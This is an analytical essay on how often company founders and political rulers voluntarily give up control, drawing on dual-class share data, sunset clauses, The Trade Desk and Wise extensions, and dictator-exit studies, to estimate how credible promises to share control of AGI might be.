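# When Founders and Rulers Give Up Control Voluntarily, and What It Suggests About Promises to Share Control of AGI

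## What giving up control means and how to count it

People give up control voluntarily when they surrender power they could probably have kept over a company, a state or another organisation. Founders do this when they part with shares that outvote everyone else's, and rulers do it when they hand a government to an electorate that may vote out their allies. People who are still gathering power often promise to give it up later. For example, a general who has seized the capital names a date for elections, or a founder tells investors that her special voting rights will lapse. How often do such people keep their promises?

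Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Whoever first controlled such a system might hold an unusual amount of economic and political power, and some developers have said that they will share that control in time. Since no one has yet handed over control of AGI, we can try to estimate a base rate from the long history of founders and rulers. A base rate is the share of comparable past cases in which an outcome occurred. If 10 of 100 comparable founders kept such a promise, 10% is a sensible starting estimate for the next founder, to be adjusted for the particulars of the case. The hard part is deciding which cases are comparable and what counts as keeping the promise.

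### Control, office and ownership

Suppose a company has 100 shares. The founder holds 13, which carry ten votes each, and outside investors hold the other 87, which carry one vote each. This gives her 130 of the 217 votes, or about 60%. She then resigns as chief executive, and the newspapers report that she has stepped down.

The founder has given up an office, which is a formal post. She only ever owned 13% of the company. She keeps control, which is the power to make an organisation's main decisions and to choose or remove whoever makes them. Under Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, part of the company law that governs many large American firms, the holders of a majority of the votes can remove any director, with or without cause. The board normally picks the chief executive. So the founder can replace the board, and the new board can replace her successor, even with her. Some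 companies slow this down by electing directors in three yearly batches, and their shareholders can usually remove a director early only for cause. At such a company, she would need two annual meetings to replace a majority of the board.

The economist Gardiner Means drew the same distinction in *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry* (1931). Economists of the time divided the people around a business into owners and managers, and Means argued for a third category, those who control it. For example, a child may own a business while a guardian has all the power over it. In a corporation, Means placed control with whoever has the "actual power to select the board of directors", whether through votes, a legal device or pressure. In his most striking example, the Van Sweringen brothers invested less than twenty million dollars of their own and used a chain of holding companies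 to control eight major railroads with assets of over two billion dollars.

A company with dual-class shares has one class, usually held by the founders, with more votes per share than the class it sells to the public. Delaware Code's *§ 151. Classes and series of stock; redemption; rights* allows classes of stock with full, limited or no voting powers. Adams and Ferreira (2026), in *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*, give the example of SpaceX, which listed in June 2026. Elon Musk has about 42% of the claim on its cash flows and more than 80% of the votes. They find that the proportion of American companies going public with unequal votes rose from about 10% in 2000 to about 35% in 2025. Some of these companies adopt a sunset clause, a charter provision that turns the super-voting shares into ordinary ones on a date or after some event. Aran, Broughman and Pollman (2025), in *CEO Turnover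 at Dual-Class Firms*, found that most changes of chief executive at such firms came well before any sunset clause took effect.

A stockholder can control a company with less than half of the votes. Delaware's statute also treats someone with at least a third of the votes as a controlling stockholder if that stake and authority over management together give them power equivalent to a majority holder's. The courts have disagreed about how low the figure can go. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What History Tells Us About Non-Majority Control* (2026) describes one line of decisions that took 35% as the practical minimum and another that considered all sources of influence and accepted less. A founder who sells down from 60% of the votes to 40% may therefore still control the company.

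Votes can also overstate control. A research summary on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2023) reports that a substantial number of founders were forced or pressured out of the chief executive's job while keeping important signs of control. Means had similarly noticed that a bank can dictate policy to a company deeply in its debt without choosing a single director. A voting majority is strong evidence of control, but one still has to ask what happened when others challenged the holder.

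### Four tests for a handover

Four facts determine whether a departure counts as voluntarily giving up control: whether the holder could have stayed, whether real power changed hands, who received it, and whether the holder could take it back.

Resignation letters are poor evidence of whether someone could have stayed. Abdelaziz Bouteflika of Algeria resigned in 2019 after 20 years as president, and José Eduardo dos Santos of Angola retired in 2017 after 38. A list of resignations would treat them alike. The American Foreign Policy Council's *Dictator Demise Study* lists dos Santos under "Voluntary Retirement" and Bouteflika under "Protests, Resigned", and notes that a popular uprising and the military forced Bouteflika out.

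Term limits make it harder to judge whether a leader gave up control voluntarily. A term limit is a constitutional rule that caps how long or how often one person may hold an office. A president who leaves on the last lawful day has given up control if he could have had the limit repealed, or ignored it and stayed in power. If the courts and the army would have enforced the limit, he had no further term to give up. The same exit can therefore be voluntary in one country and compulsory in another, even if their constitutions have the same wording.

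A ruler who gives up office voluntarily may still keep power. Rafael Trujillo did not formally hold the presidency of the Dominican Republic between August 1938 and May 1942, yet he ruled throughout. For this reason, the dataset of political leaders in *Introducing Archigos* (Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza) lists whoever actually held power, and does not count Trujillo's absence from the presidency as an exit. A former president can get around a term limit in the same way, by governing through a friend, because the limit only restricts who holds the office.

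It also matters who receives control. Control can go to an heir, to a successor the holder chooses, or to a broader institution, meaning a body that the former holder neither appoints nor can overrule, such as an electorate, a parliament or an independent trust. A trust fails this definition if the founder picks its trustees every year. If she picks only the first trustees, and they then choose their own successors, it comes closer to the definition with each replacement. Political scientists have begun to record this difference for states. *Introducing Regular Turnover Details, 1960–2015* (Licht 2022) records whether each new leader was an heir to the old one or a challenger. The choice of measure matters a great deal because a dictatorship can survive a change of dictator. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) compared their own record of how autocratic regimes end with two common substitutes,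 changes of leader and transitions to democracy, and showed that a researcher's choice of data can determine the answer.

Finally, some handovers can be reversed. The hypothetical founder with 60% of the votes can return whenever she likes. If she had converted her shares into ordinary ones, she would hold 13% of the votes and would need the consent of many other people to return. It may take years to find out whether a handover is reversible. Trujillo was president again in 1942, so an observer who stopped looking in 1939 would have wrongly counted his handover as permanent.

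### The arithmetic of a base rate

Suppose 200 people control comparable companies and states, and someone follows them for twenty years. At the end, 110 are still in control, 20 have died in control, and opponents have removed 40. The remaining 30 have resigned, 18 because they were about to be removed and 12 although they could have stayed. Of those 12, eight passed control to a relative or a chosen successor and four to a broader institution. The table below is calculated from these invented figures.

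| What one counts | Cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Resignations, among all departures | 30 of 90 | 33% |
| Unforced resignations, among all departures | 12 of 90 | 13% |
| Unforced resignations, among people nobody forced out | 12 of 142 | 8% |
| Unforced resignations, among everyone | 12 of 200 | 6% |
| Unforced handovers to a broader institution, among everyone | 4 of 200 | 2% |

The 33% is the share of departures that were resignations. To weigh a promise, we need the share of resignations among everyone who could have stayed, including all those who did. Whether to also include the 58 whom others removed or were about to remove is arguable. Most of them presumably had secure years before the trouble started, when they could have left and chose not to, which is a reason to use 200 as the denominator rather than 142. Either way, the rate is much lower than 33%.

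Adams and Ferreira faced a version of this problem with real companies. Among chief executives whose replacement they could observe, those in charge when the company went public stayed another 4.66 years at single-class firms and 3.95 years at dual-class firms. That comparison leaves out everyone still in the job, who may be the most entrenched. Adding the unfinished tenures gave 4.36 and 3.64 years, so the single-class figure was still higher. Including them only partly solves the problem, because an unfinished tenure at a recently listed firm is short whatever its chief executive intends.

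The numerator can be inflated by people who resign under a threat that outsiders never see. Jenter and Lewellen (2020), in *Performance-Induced CEO Turnover*, estimated how common this is among chief executives without having to judge their motives. They measured how often chief executives leave when their company is doing very well, and attributed any departures above that rate to worse performance. Earlier studies had classed about 20% of departures as forced. Jenter and Lewellen estimated that close to half would not have happened had performance been good, including 41% of those usually classed as voluntary, or about 33 of the 80 "voluntary" departures in every 100. Not all 33 were forced, since a chief executive may simply tire of a failing company. But a researcher who counts every departure classed as voluntary will include many people who had little left to give up.

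The same problem arises with rulers, and newer datasets on their exits try to address it. *Codebook* (Chatterton, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) separates voluntary retirement from ill health and from term limits or election defeat. The older Archigos dataset grouped retirement, term limits and defeat together.

Fame also distorts the count. The best-known man to give up power is probably Cincinnatus, who in the traditional story left his farm to become dictator of Rome, won his war and went home. A Roman dictator was a magistrate given sweeping powers for a particular emergency. *The Date, Modalities and Legacy of Sulla's Abdication of His Dictatorship* (Vervaet, 2018) gives the traditional maximum term as six months, so Cincinnatus left an office that was due to expire anyway. Key to Umbria's *Roman Republic* cites a count of 20 dictatorships in the 140 or so years before 367 BC, along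 with the historian Timothy Cornell's warning that many of them may never have happened. World History Encyclopedia calls the story of Cincinnatus's own second dictatorship a myth. If the other dictators also left on time, he was following routine, but if much of the list is legend, nobody can calculate a rate from it. Obscurity distorts the count in the other direction, since a founder whose extra votes lapse quietly at a mid-sized company may never enter a dataset.

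The last problem, selection, would remain even with a perfect count. People who accept limits may differ from people who refuse them. Suppose that 50 of the 200 people had promised at the outset to give up control, and that nine of the 12 unforced resignations came from this group. Then 18% of those who promised resigned without being forced to, against 2% of those who did not promise. This difference would not show that promises work, because the people who promised may have been the ones who already meant to leave. In that case, the promise revealed their intention but did nothing to hold them to it.

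Scholars of international law have had this argument about treaties. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, von Stein (2005) asked whether states comply with the treaties they sign because they signed them, or because the conditions that led them to sign also lead them to comply. A reply, *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), accepted that selection is a real problem but argued that a commitment can both screen and constrain. That seems right, so a gap like the one between 18% and 2% cannot by itself show how much the promise changed behavior. Better evidence comes from limits that bound people who had not chosen them, or from people who later wanted to stay but could not.

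The distinction matters most for promises that are easy to make. Founders who intend to stay in control tend to avoid promises that require a real sacrifice, such as writing an expiry date for their control into the company's charter. But when investors, staff or the public expect every founder to promise, founders will do so whether or not they mean to leave. The 18% comes from an earlier, more selective group, so it would be too high an estimate for these founders.

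## Why people who hold control tend to keep it

Someone who could keep control will give it up only if leaving looks better than staying. As an inequality, the holder leaves only if

L + P > S

where L is the value of life after leaving, P is the value of any payment for leaving that the holder can enforce, and S is the value of staying. All three are the holder's own estimates, and they include safety and status as well as money. A promise to leave is not one of the terms. It matters only if it changes one of them, for example if breaking it would cost the holder allies and so lower S.

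A ruler who fears prosecution may stay in office even if he would prefer a safe retirement. Suppose a secure life in office is worth 100 to him, a quiet retirement 70, and prison −100. If he sees a 20% chance that a coup will put him in prison, staying is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60. If he sees a 10% chance that his successor will prosecute and imprison him, leaving is worth 0.9 × 70 − 0.1 × 100 = 53, so he stays. With these numbers, any risk of prosecution above about 6% is enough to keep him in office. His successor might offer a pension worth 20 to make up the difference, but if the ruler sees only a 25% chance of receiving it, the offer adds 5, and leaving is worth 58, still less than staying.

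It is easier to pay a founder to give up control. The hypothetical founder with 13% of the shares and 60% of the votes has a company worth $1 billion, so her shares are worth $130 million. Control also gives her $40 million in private benefits, which the other owners do not share, such as pet projects and jobs for friends. If she gave up her extra votes, the company would be worth $1.1 billion. Her shares would gain $13 million, but she would lose the $40 million, so she keeps the votes. The other shareholders would gain $87 million if she gave them up, so they can afford to pay her $30 million to do it. She would then have $173 million, compared with $170 million if she kept her votes. They can sign a contract that pays her on the day her shares convert, and a court will enforce it.

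### Why a successor's promise is weak

The founder's deal illustrates the Coase theorem. If people can bargain without cost, they should reach an efficient arrangement whoever holds the rights at the start. Under the political version, they should likewise agree on efficient policies whoever has the most bargaining power. If this version were true, a country could buy out a harmful dictator.

In *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003), the economist Daron Acemoglu argued that deals to pay rulers to give up power fail because nobody can enforce them. The state enforces private contracts, but no higher authority can enforce a contract against whoever controls the state. Imagine a dictator who takes 30 a year from an economy that produces 100. A democracy would produce 150, so the citizens could pay him 40 a year to leave and still have 110, compared with 70 now. But once he has handed over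 the army and the treasury, the citizens can stop paying. If he keeps the army to make them pay, he has not given up control, and they have no guarantee that he will settle for 40.

The problem is worst when power shifts quickly. A ruler who hands over one ministry at a time can stop if the other side breaks its word. But at some point he can no longer punish a breach, and he has to consider what his successor will want to do after that.

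Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas tested the theory in a laboratory experiment, reported in *The Political Coase Theorem*. Groups achieved better outcomes when players had more ways to commit themselves. This held even when only some players could make commitments, and even when the group had to redistribute political power to use them. The experiment supports Acemoglu's diagnosis, but it had an experimenter to enforce the rules, and a departing dictator has no such enforcer.

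A successor may also sincerely promise a former ruler safety but break the promise later. Voters may demand a trial, or the former ruler's remaining friends in the army may start to look dangerous. A later government may not feel bound by the promise. Keeping some loyal troops would protect the former ruler, but it would also give his successor a reason to move against him.

Goemans and colleagues studied leaders who lost power between 1875 and 2004 and recorded what happened to them in the following year. They separated regular exits, which followed the country's rules and conventions, from irregular ones such as coups and revolts.

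| Worst outcome within a year | After a regular exit (1,893 leaders) | After an irregular exit (567 leaders) |
|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 93% | 19% |
| Exile | 5% | 43% |
| Prison, including house arrest | 2% | 18% |
| Death | 0.2% | 20% |

The 93% comes largely from leaders for whom leaving was safe. Many of the regular exits were by elected politicians who lost a vote or reached the end of a term and had little to fear from a court, while leaders who expected punishment had good reason to stay. The table is therefore weak evidence that a dictator would be safe leaving early and by the rules. A better comparison may be the 56 transitions to democracy since 1974 that Goemans and colleagues examined. In 16 of them, or 29%, the previous ruler went into exile or prison, and the ruler in the example above would stay even if the risk were only 10%.

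The one-year window also misses later punishment. The dataset lists Augusto Pinochet of Chile as unpunished, because British police did not arrest him until eight years after he left the presidency.

Goemans and colleagues found that leaders who entered office irregularly were over three times more likely to lose it irregularly. The risk of a coup makes staying in power less attractive to these leaders, but leaving is less attractive too, because a ruler who took power by force has shown his successors how little the rules protect anyone.

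### Why an early promise becomes costlier to keep

The value of staying can rise over time. Kim, Levit and Michaely (2026), in *The Dynamic Trade-Off of Dual-Class Shares*, model a founder who diverts part of the company's cash flow to herself before paying dividends. The part she diverts after t years is

b(t) = φ(1 − e^(−τt))

where φ is the most she can ever divert and τ is the speed at which she becomes entrenched. The diversion need not be theft. It can also mean avoiding unpleasant decisions that would help shareholders, or pursuing projects that lose money but that she enjoys.

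The table below uses illustrative values of φ = 0.2 and τ = 0.1. The last column assumes cash flow starts at $100 million a year and grows continuously at 5%.

| Year | Share of cash flow diverted | Amount per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9% | $2 million |
| 5 | 7.9% | $10 million |
| 10 | 12.6% | $21 million |
| 20 | 17.3% | $47 million |

A founder who promises in year 1 to give up control in year 10 is promising to forgo about ten times the annual benefit she gets from control now. With perfect foresight, she knows this when she makes the promise. But anything she gained by promising, such as the goodwill of early investors, came at the beginning, and by year 10 only the sacrifice remains. If she judges that sacrifice by what control is worth to her in year 1, she may promise sincerely and later find that she does not want to give it up. In the model, she never has a reason to resign voluntarily,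 and shareholders dismiss her as soon as they have the power to.

Leaving office may also become less attractive to a ruler over time, since each year in power can give a successor more to prosecute him for.

The model also gives a reason to let founders keep control. Shareholders cannot commit to keeping a founder once she has built the company, and if she expects them to remove her, she will put in less effort. Extra votes solve this problem by protecting her future private benefits. Kim and colleagues found that when American companies adopted dual-class shares, their market value rose relative to the book value of their capital, compared with companies that kept a single class. Ten years later, the advantage had essentially disappeared. This fits a model in which the founder's effort helps everyone early on and her growing private benefits gradually use up the gain.

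The growth of private benefits is an assumption of the model, so the paper looks for evidence of it in the price of votes. At some dual-class companies, investors can buy both the shares with more votes and the shares with fewer, and the difference in price gives a rough estimate of what the extra votes are worth. The average premium was 5.1%, at which a ten-vote share would cost about $104.60 when a one-vote share costs $100. Compared with the youngest quarter of companies, premiums were 4.8 percentage points higher in the second-oldest quarter and 9.6 points higher in the oldest, after adjusting for fixed differences between companies and for changes over the years.

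The sample is fairly small, with 114 companies between 1980 and 2022, and the 4.8-point difference narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The sample also leaves out many of the most relevant founders, because the ten-vote shares at the typical dual-class company do not trade and so have no market price, as Adams and Ferreira note. They also warn against treating the premium as a direct measure of private benefits, citing a model by Levit, Malenko and Maug (2026) in which votes can carry a premium even though the company has no controlling shareholder. Levit is also an author of the study of company age.

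Kim and colleagues also found evidence that does not depend on the price of votes. Among companies with weak sales growth, where a manager might need to cut back, they measured how closely investment followed the company's opportunities. Investment responded less at older dual-class companies than at older single-class companies, but there was no such difference among young companies. Founders who have been in control for a long time may be reluctant to shrink what they built. Control probably becomes more valuable to its holder with time, but the evidence is too limited to estimate how fast.

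### Wanting to be the one who decides

People may also value control for its own sake. *The Lure of Authority* (Fehr, Herz and Wilkening, 2013) found that participants in an experiment often kept the authority to choose a project when delegating it would have earned them more. They may have done this partly to avoid risk, since delegating meant depending on someone else's effort.

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, designed an experiment to rule out that explanation. Each participant in charge of a project could keep the decision about it or delegate it to a partner, who might prefer a different option. She had to name the lowest effort from her partner at which she would delegate. At that level, keeping the decision and delegating it should have appealed to her about equally. The experimenters then offered her the same two sets of chances and payoffs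 as lotteries, with no decision attached, and measured the smallest guaranteed payment she would accept in place of each.

A participant who cared only about money and risk should have valued the two lotteries equally. On average, participants valued the lottery that matched delegation about 17% more, which means they had refused to delegate until it offered noticeably better prospects than deciding for themselves. A large majority placed some value on the right to decide.

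An effect of this size could matter in a close case. If the ruler in the first example valued staying 17% more, staying would be worth about 70 to him, and he would no longer have a reason to retire even if retirement were perfectly safe. But the participants had held their authority for only minutes and were playing for modest sums. Nobody knows whether the percentage would be larger or smaller for someone who had run a country for twenty years.

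Others want control because of what they think would happen without it. Adams and Ferreira quote Elon Musk on why he wanted more control at Tesla, which has a single class of shares. He was uncomfortable with "building a robot army here and then being ousted". Money does little to resolve this kind of worry, because paying someone to leave does not make the successor more trustworthy. A holder who sincerely believes he is protecting others may therefore be harder to buy out than one who enjoys the perks.

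### Could extra votes make control easier to transfer?

Ferreira, Ornelas and Turner (2015) used a model to argue that separating votes from the right to a company's cash flow can make it easier for control to pass to a better manager. This is nearly the opposite of the impression so far that extra votes help founders stay. Adams and Ferreira review the model, and Daniel Ferreira is an author of both works.

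In a company with one vote per share, a newcomer who wants control may have to buy a large block of shares from the incumbent manager. The incumbent knows more than the newcomer about what those shares are worth under her management, and she can use this advantage to demand a high price. The newcomer may then abandon the purchase, even though both would have gained from the change of control.

If control moves without any transfer of shares or money, the incumbent and the newcomer each report how well they could run the company, and the better one takes over. Neither has a reason to lie, because both own shares and want them to be worth as much as possible.

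This result assumes that two large shareholders negotiate directly and that each has private information about his or her own ability. The simple version above also assumes that they care only about the company's value and get no private benefits from running it. In an extended version, whoever is in charge must own a minimum stake, perhaps to give them a reason to manage well. Some shares then have to change hands along with control, and an efficient transfer may be impossible if the incumbent starts with too large a stake. When a transfer is possible, the best arrangement compensates her with a golden parachute, a payment for losing control, made in company shares.

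The assumption about private benefits matters most, because without them the founder with 13% of the company would gladly make way for anyone who could raise its value. If control is worth $40 million to her and nobody pays her to leave, a successor would have to add more than $308 million to the company's value for her 13% share of the gain to cover her loss. If she owned half the company, $80 million would be enough. A small stake therefore gives her less reason to step aside unpaid, even though it makes it cheaper for a newcomer to buy her out.

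Adams and Ferreira point to some evidence for the optimistic view. Bauguess and colleagues (2012) found that a change in control became more likely when insiders reduced their claim on a company's cash flow but kept their voting control. Based on Adams and Ferreira's tenure figures, chief executives also do not appear to stay longer at dual-class companies. However, a founder can leave that job and keep her votes.

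The theory is harder to apply to rulers. The nearest equivalent to a founder who keeps her shares would be a dictator who gives up power and keeps his fortune. The founder still legally owns her shares after she leaves, but the dictator keeps his fortune only as long as the new government lets him.

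## Share structures with an expiry date

A founder can make a legally enforceable promise to give up control by putting a sunset clause in the company's charter when it first sells shares to the public. She makes this promise when she needs investors, but it takes effect years later, when she may value control more. Sunset clauses are therefore a good test of whether an early promise can bind someone who later wants to keep control. Whether the clause binds her depends largely on who can amend the charter before it takes effect.

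### What triggers a sunset clause

The simplest clauses set an expiry date, usually the seventh or tenth anniversary of the company's listing. On that day, the hypothetical founder with 13% of the shares would drop from 60% of the votes to 13%, however well the company was doing.

Some expiry dates are conditional, ending the control of founders who have sold a lot of stock but letting those who have kept it stay in control for longer. *Sunrise, Sunset* (Winden, 2018) examines the charters of 139 American dual-class companies. At RingCentral, a software company, the seven-year limit does not apply to a shareholder who still has at least half of the super-voting shares he held at listing. At Ironwood Pharmaceuticals, the extra votes lapse after eight years if the super-voting class has shrunk enough, and otherwise after 28.

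A dilution clause takes effect when the super-voting shares fall below a set proportion of all shares, most often 10%. Suppose the founder keeps her 13 shares while the company issues 31 new ordinary shares to pay its staff. She now has 13 of 131 shares, or 9.9%, which triggers the clause and cuts her votes from 52% of the total to 9.9%. She can delay this by not selling and by issuing fewer new shares, but growing companies often pay employees in shares. A divestment clause is better for her because it depends only on how many super-voting shares remain or how many she has sold, so issuing new ordinary shares doesn't affect it.

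Other clauses depend on events in the founder's life, such as death, incapacity or leaving the company. Incapacity can matter a great deal, as it did at the media company Viacom. Sumner Redstone kept control even after he reportedly could no longer speak coherently, although public investors owned 90% of the company. Some clauses only reduce the founder's votes. At Bentley Systems, each super-voting share drops from 29 votes to 11 once no founder is a director or officer.

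In *The Contractual Limits of Control*, Petrucci (2025) counted the expiry clauses at 325 listed American companies that have unequal voting shares and are worth at least $200 million each. Many of these companies have more than one such clause.

| Trigger | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer or sale of the super-voting shares | 232 | 71% |
| Dilution of the super-voting class | 152 | 47% |
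| Death or incapacity of the holder | 114 | 35% |
| A vote by the super-voting shareholders themselves | 94 | 29% |
| A date | 71 | 22% |
| The founder leaving the company's employment | 41 | 13% |
| Other events, such as the end of a marriage | 22 | 7% |

Winden concluded that 74 of his 139 companies, or 53%, had no effective sunset, although 78% had some kind of sunset clause. He excluded clauses too weak to matter, including those that let a founder pass the extra votes to relatives. The most common clause applies only when a founder parts with her shares, so she can keep her votes for life. A clause that lets super-voting shareholders convert their shares by their own vote does not limit them.

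### How many companies accept a date

Winden found time limits at 25 companies, or 18% of his sample. Only 3% of the companies that listed before 2010 had one, compared with 35% of those that listed between 2010 and 2017.

Petrucci's more recent figure of 22% understates how often newly listed companies adopt an expiry date. Once the date passes, a company has a single class of shares and drops out of her sample, while companies without an expiry date stay in it indefinitely. Among companies that had listed in the previous four years, too recently for a typical expiry date to have passed, 46% had one.

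Minerva Analytics, a British firm that advises investors on how to vote, gives a much lower figure, but its numbers do not add up. Jenkins (2025), in *Dual Class*, quotes its count of 259 American dual-class companies, of which "only 24" have a time limit. Six of these limits expire within seven years and the "remaining 28" take between eight and 50, which makes 34. Either 34 companies have a limit (13%), or the remainder should be 18 and the total is 24 (9%). The published highlights of Minerva's paper, *The Dual-Class Debate* (2025), do not include these counts, so they do not show which number is wrong.

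Even the higher figure is well below Petrucci's 22%. The two sources otherwise agree closely. In both, nearly four-fifths of companies have some kind of sunset clause, and Minerva's 120 companies with dilution clauses make up 46% of its total, compared with 47% in Petrucci's. Petrucci's count of time limits is probably the better guide, since it is at least internally consistent.

The length of the limit matters as much as its existence. The Council of Institutional Investors, an American association of pension funds and other large investors, has campaigned for limits of seven years or less. Its officers Bertsch and Mahoney (2019) reported in *Letter to Delaware State Bar Association* that the average limit among newly listed companies fell from 10.3 years in 2016 to 7.0 years in 2018. The software company Blend Labs chose 50 years, longer than most founders' careers.

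### Who can change the date

How easily a founder can remove a sunset clause depends on the rules for amending the charter. Under Delaware's default rules, the board must propose an amendment and a majority of all votes must support it. A founder with 60% of the votes can pass the amendment alone and replace directors who refuse to propose it. The law gives ordinary shareholders a separate vote only if the amendment would harm the powers or special rights of their class.

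Companies can make some decisions harder to pass. Petrucci found that about two-thirds of charters require ordinary shareholders to approve certain decisions separately, most commonly amending the charter and issuing more super-voting shares. Most companies also require a supermajority for some decisions, typically two-thirds of the votes. A founder with 60% of the votes can't reach that threshold alone, but one with 70% can. Some supermajority rules apply only after the founder's class has lost its majority, and they then make it harder for everyone else to overrule her.

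A founder who extends her own control gets something the other shareholders do not, so Delaware courts may also examine whether the terms and the process were fair to them. This "entire fairness" review is expensive and unpredictable. A controlling shareholder can avoid it by following a procedure called MFW, after a 2014 case about M & F Worldwide. She must accept from the outset that the deal needs approval from both an independent committee of directors and a majority-of-the-minority vote, which counts only shareholders independent of her. The committee must be free to refuse and must negotiate carefully, and the shareholders must be properly informed and not coerced. A court will then generally defer to the result.

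*Extending Dual Class Stock* (Berger, Fisch and Davidoff Solomon, 2023) identifies problems with both routes. Its main objection to the MFW procedure is that independent shareholders may vote down an extension that would have been good for the company, because large investors tend to oppose unequal voting rights as a matter of policy. A founder who does not follow the procedure faces the fairness review, and the fairness of an extension is hard to measure. Experts can estimate what minority shares are worth when a controlling shareholder buys them out, but no similar method exists for pricing another five years of a founder's control.

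A company can also prolong a founder's control without changing a sunset clause. Google did so by creating a class of shares with no votes, which it could issue without diluting its founders' voting power. The company settled a lawsuit over the plan and paid about $522 million to the holders of the new shares. According to Winden, the judge doubted that the company should pay when its founders benefited. Facebook dropped a similar plan in 2017 when shareholders sued.

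### What happened when the clauses came due

Winden's *Sunrise, Sunset* lists all 25 companies with time limits on their share structures and what happened to those whose limits had ended by 2018. The table below adds two companies that extended their limits in 2025.

| Outcome | Companies |
|---|---|
| Expired on the date | Rockwell Automation (1997), Texas Roadhouse (2009), Groupon (2016), MaxLinear (2017) |
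| Ended early | Yelp (2016) |
| Company sold first | Kayak (2013) |
| Extended | The Trade Desk (2025), Wise (2025) |

Yelp's share structure had a seven-year limit that would have ended it in 2019, but its 10% dilution clause took effect first. Kayak also had a seven-year limit, but the company was acquired about a year after it listed, before the limit could take effect.

The Council's officers also report four conversions. Bertsch, Borrus and colleagues (2018), in *Petition to NYSE on Multiclass Sunset Provisions*, tracked 25 companies that had listed with time limits since 2004 and described the four conversions among them as smooth. A year later, Bertsch and Mahoney counted 28 companies, still with four conversions. These cannot be the same four as Winden's, which include Rockwell, because Rockwell adopted its clause in 1987. The fourth may be Yelp. Berger and colleagues name EVO Payments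 as another company where a sunset clause took effect, but don't say what kind of clause it was.

The table omits the outcomes at another 11 of Winden's 25 companies, whose limits could have expired between 2018 and 2025 under their original terms. Apart from the two extensions, it also omits every company that has adopted a time limit since 2017.

The table can't show how often companies extend their limits, because the two of its eight companies that did so, The Trade Desk and Wise, were included for that reason. Winden's list is a better sample, since he chose companies without regard to how their clauses ended. None of the five that reached the end of their clause without a sale had extended it. But with only five cases, there would be about a one-in-six chance of seeing no extensions even if 30% of founders secured them.

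The four expiries also leave the founders' motives unclear. Some may have wanted to keep their extra votes and failed to find support, while others may have been happy to let them go. Only cases of the first kind would show that the clause made founders give up votes they wanted to keep.

### The Trade Desk

The Trade Desk, which sells technology for buying online advertisements, listed in 2016 with no expiry date on its super-voting shares, but its charter had a 10% dilution clause. By March 2020, the super-voting shares had fallen to 11.2% of the total. The company was still issuing ordinary shares to employees, and it expected the clause to take effect by early 2021 even if its co-founder and chief executive, Jeff Green, stopped selling his own shares. Green held 98% of the super-voting shares and about 55% of the votes.

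The board set up a special committee, which negotiated with Green. They agreed to replace the dilution clause with one that would end the extra votes after five years, or earlier if Green was removed as chief executive. Ordinary shareholders would receive some additional rights in return.

The amendment needed two-thirds of all votes and a majority-of-the-minority vote. The company postponed the shareholders' meeting by two weeks to continue talking to investors, and on December 22, 2020, holders of 52% of the independent shares approved. The Trade Desk (2020) described this as "overwhelming support" from the ordinary shareholders who voted. That can be true, since the 52% is a share of all independent shares, including those whose owners did not vote.

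The final date of December 2025 was therefore already an extension. Someone who read only the new charter would have seen a founder accepting a five-year limit on his control, but not that his control had been due to end within months.

A pension fund sued, arguing that no independent committee acting in good faith would keep a founder in control when he was about to lose his extra votes. In July 2022, the Delaware Court of Chancery ruled against the fund. The court reasoned that a director could honestly believe companies do best under their founders, and that because the company had followed the MFW procedure, a judge should not decide whether the shareholders had made a bad deal.

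The Trade Desk moved its legal home from Delaware to Nevada in 2024. In August 2025, four months before the extra votes were due to expire, it proposed extending them to December 22, 2035. Grogan-Fenn reports in *Double Trouble* (2025) that the company called its dual-class structure "more important than ever" because the advertising industry was at a turning point. The same proposal included a waiver of jury trials for internal disputes and some administrative changes, so shareholders had to accept or reject it as a whole.

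Green now controlled 48.4% of the votes. This time, his super-voting shares counted without restriction, and the company did not require separate approval from independent shareholders. The proposal passed in September, with 516.0 million votes for and 228.4 million against, out of a possible 878.4 million. If Green cast all of his votes in favor, the result breaks down as follows.

| Votes | Millions | Share of votes Green did not hold |
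|---|---|---|
| Green, in favor | 425.1 | – |
| Others in favor | 90.9 | 20% |
| Others against | 228.4 | 50% |
| Others not cast for or against | 134.0 | 30% |

About 71.5% of the votes that other shareholders cast for or against the proposal were against it. The proposal would have failed both of the tests the company applied in 2020. A majority-of-the-minority vote would have required about 227 million votes from other shareholders, and the proposal received 91 million. The two-thirds rule would have required 586 million votes in total, 70 million more than the proposal got. If a simple majority of all votes was enough in 2025, Green needed only 14 million votes besides his own, or 3% of the votes he did not hold.

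Green kept far more votes than either earlier clause would have left him. The three largest ordinary shareholders owned 23.8% of the ordinary shares but had 12.1% of all votes, which implies that the super-voting class made up about 9% of the company's shares. If the 2025 date had stood, Green's share of the votes would have fallen from 48.4% to roughly 9%. The original dilution clause would also have ended his extra votes by then, because the super-voting class was below 10% of the company's shares.

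In December 2025, Nasdaq, the exchange where the company's shares trade, reprimanded it. The new date remained in force.

The Council's 2018 petition had described time limits as "not subject to change by the controlling holder." The Trade Desk's limit changed even though most of the other shareholders who voted opposed the change, because their separate approval was not required. It is hard to know how much the move to Nevada contributed. The move took the company out of reach of the Delaware rules that had given it a reason to seek independent approval in 2020, but that does not show that the company moved for this purpose. Thomas Bolger, an analyst at Minerva, warned before the meeting that a limit is a sunset "in name only" if super-voting shareholders can vote to extend it as it approaches.

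### Wise and the bundled vote

Wise, a British money-transfer company, extended its founder-friendly share structure by ten years in late July 2025. Shareholders approved the extension in a single vote with a plan to move the company's main stock market listing to the United States. A co-founder and former chief executive had publicly urged the company to hold separate votes, which would have let shareholders approve either proposal and reject the other.

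Bundling probably put more pressure on shareholders at Wise than at The Trade Desk. Wise investors who expected an American listing to raise the value of their shares had to accept ten more years of unequal votes to get it. Few investors would have accepted the same terms to get The Trade Desk's waiver of jury trials. The size of the founder's vote probably mattered more than bundling at that company.

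The objection at Wise is notable because it came from a founder, so investors' policies against unequal votes cannot explain it. He also asked only that shareholders decide on the extra votes separately, not that the extra votes end. A combined vote cannot show how many shareholders wanted the extension.

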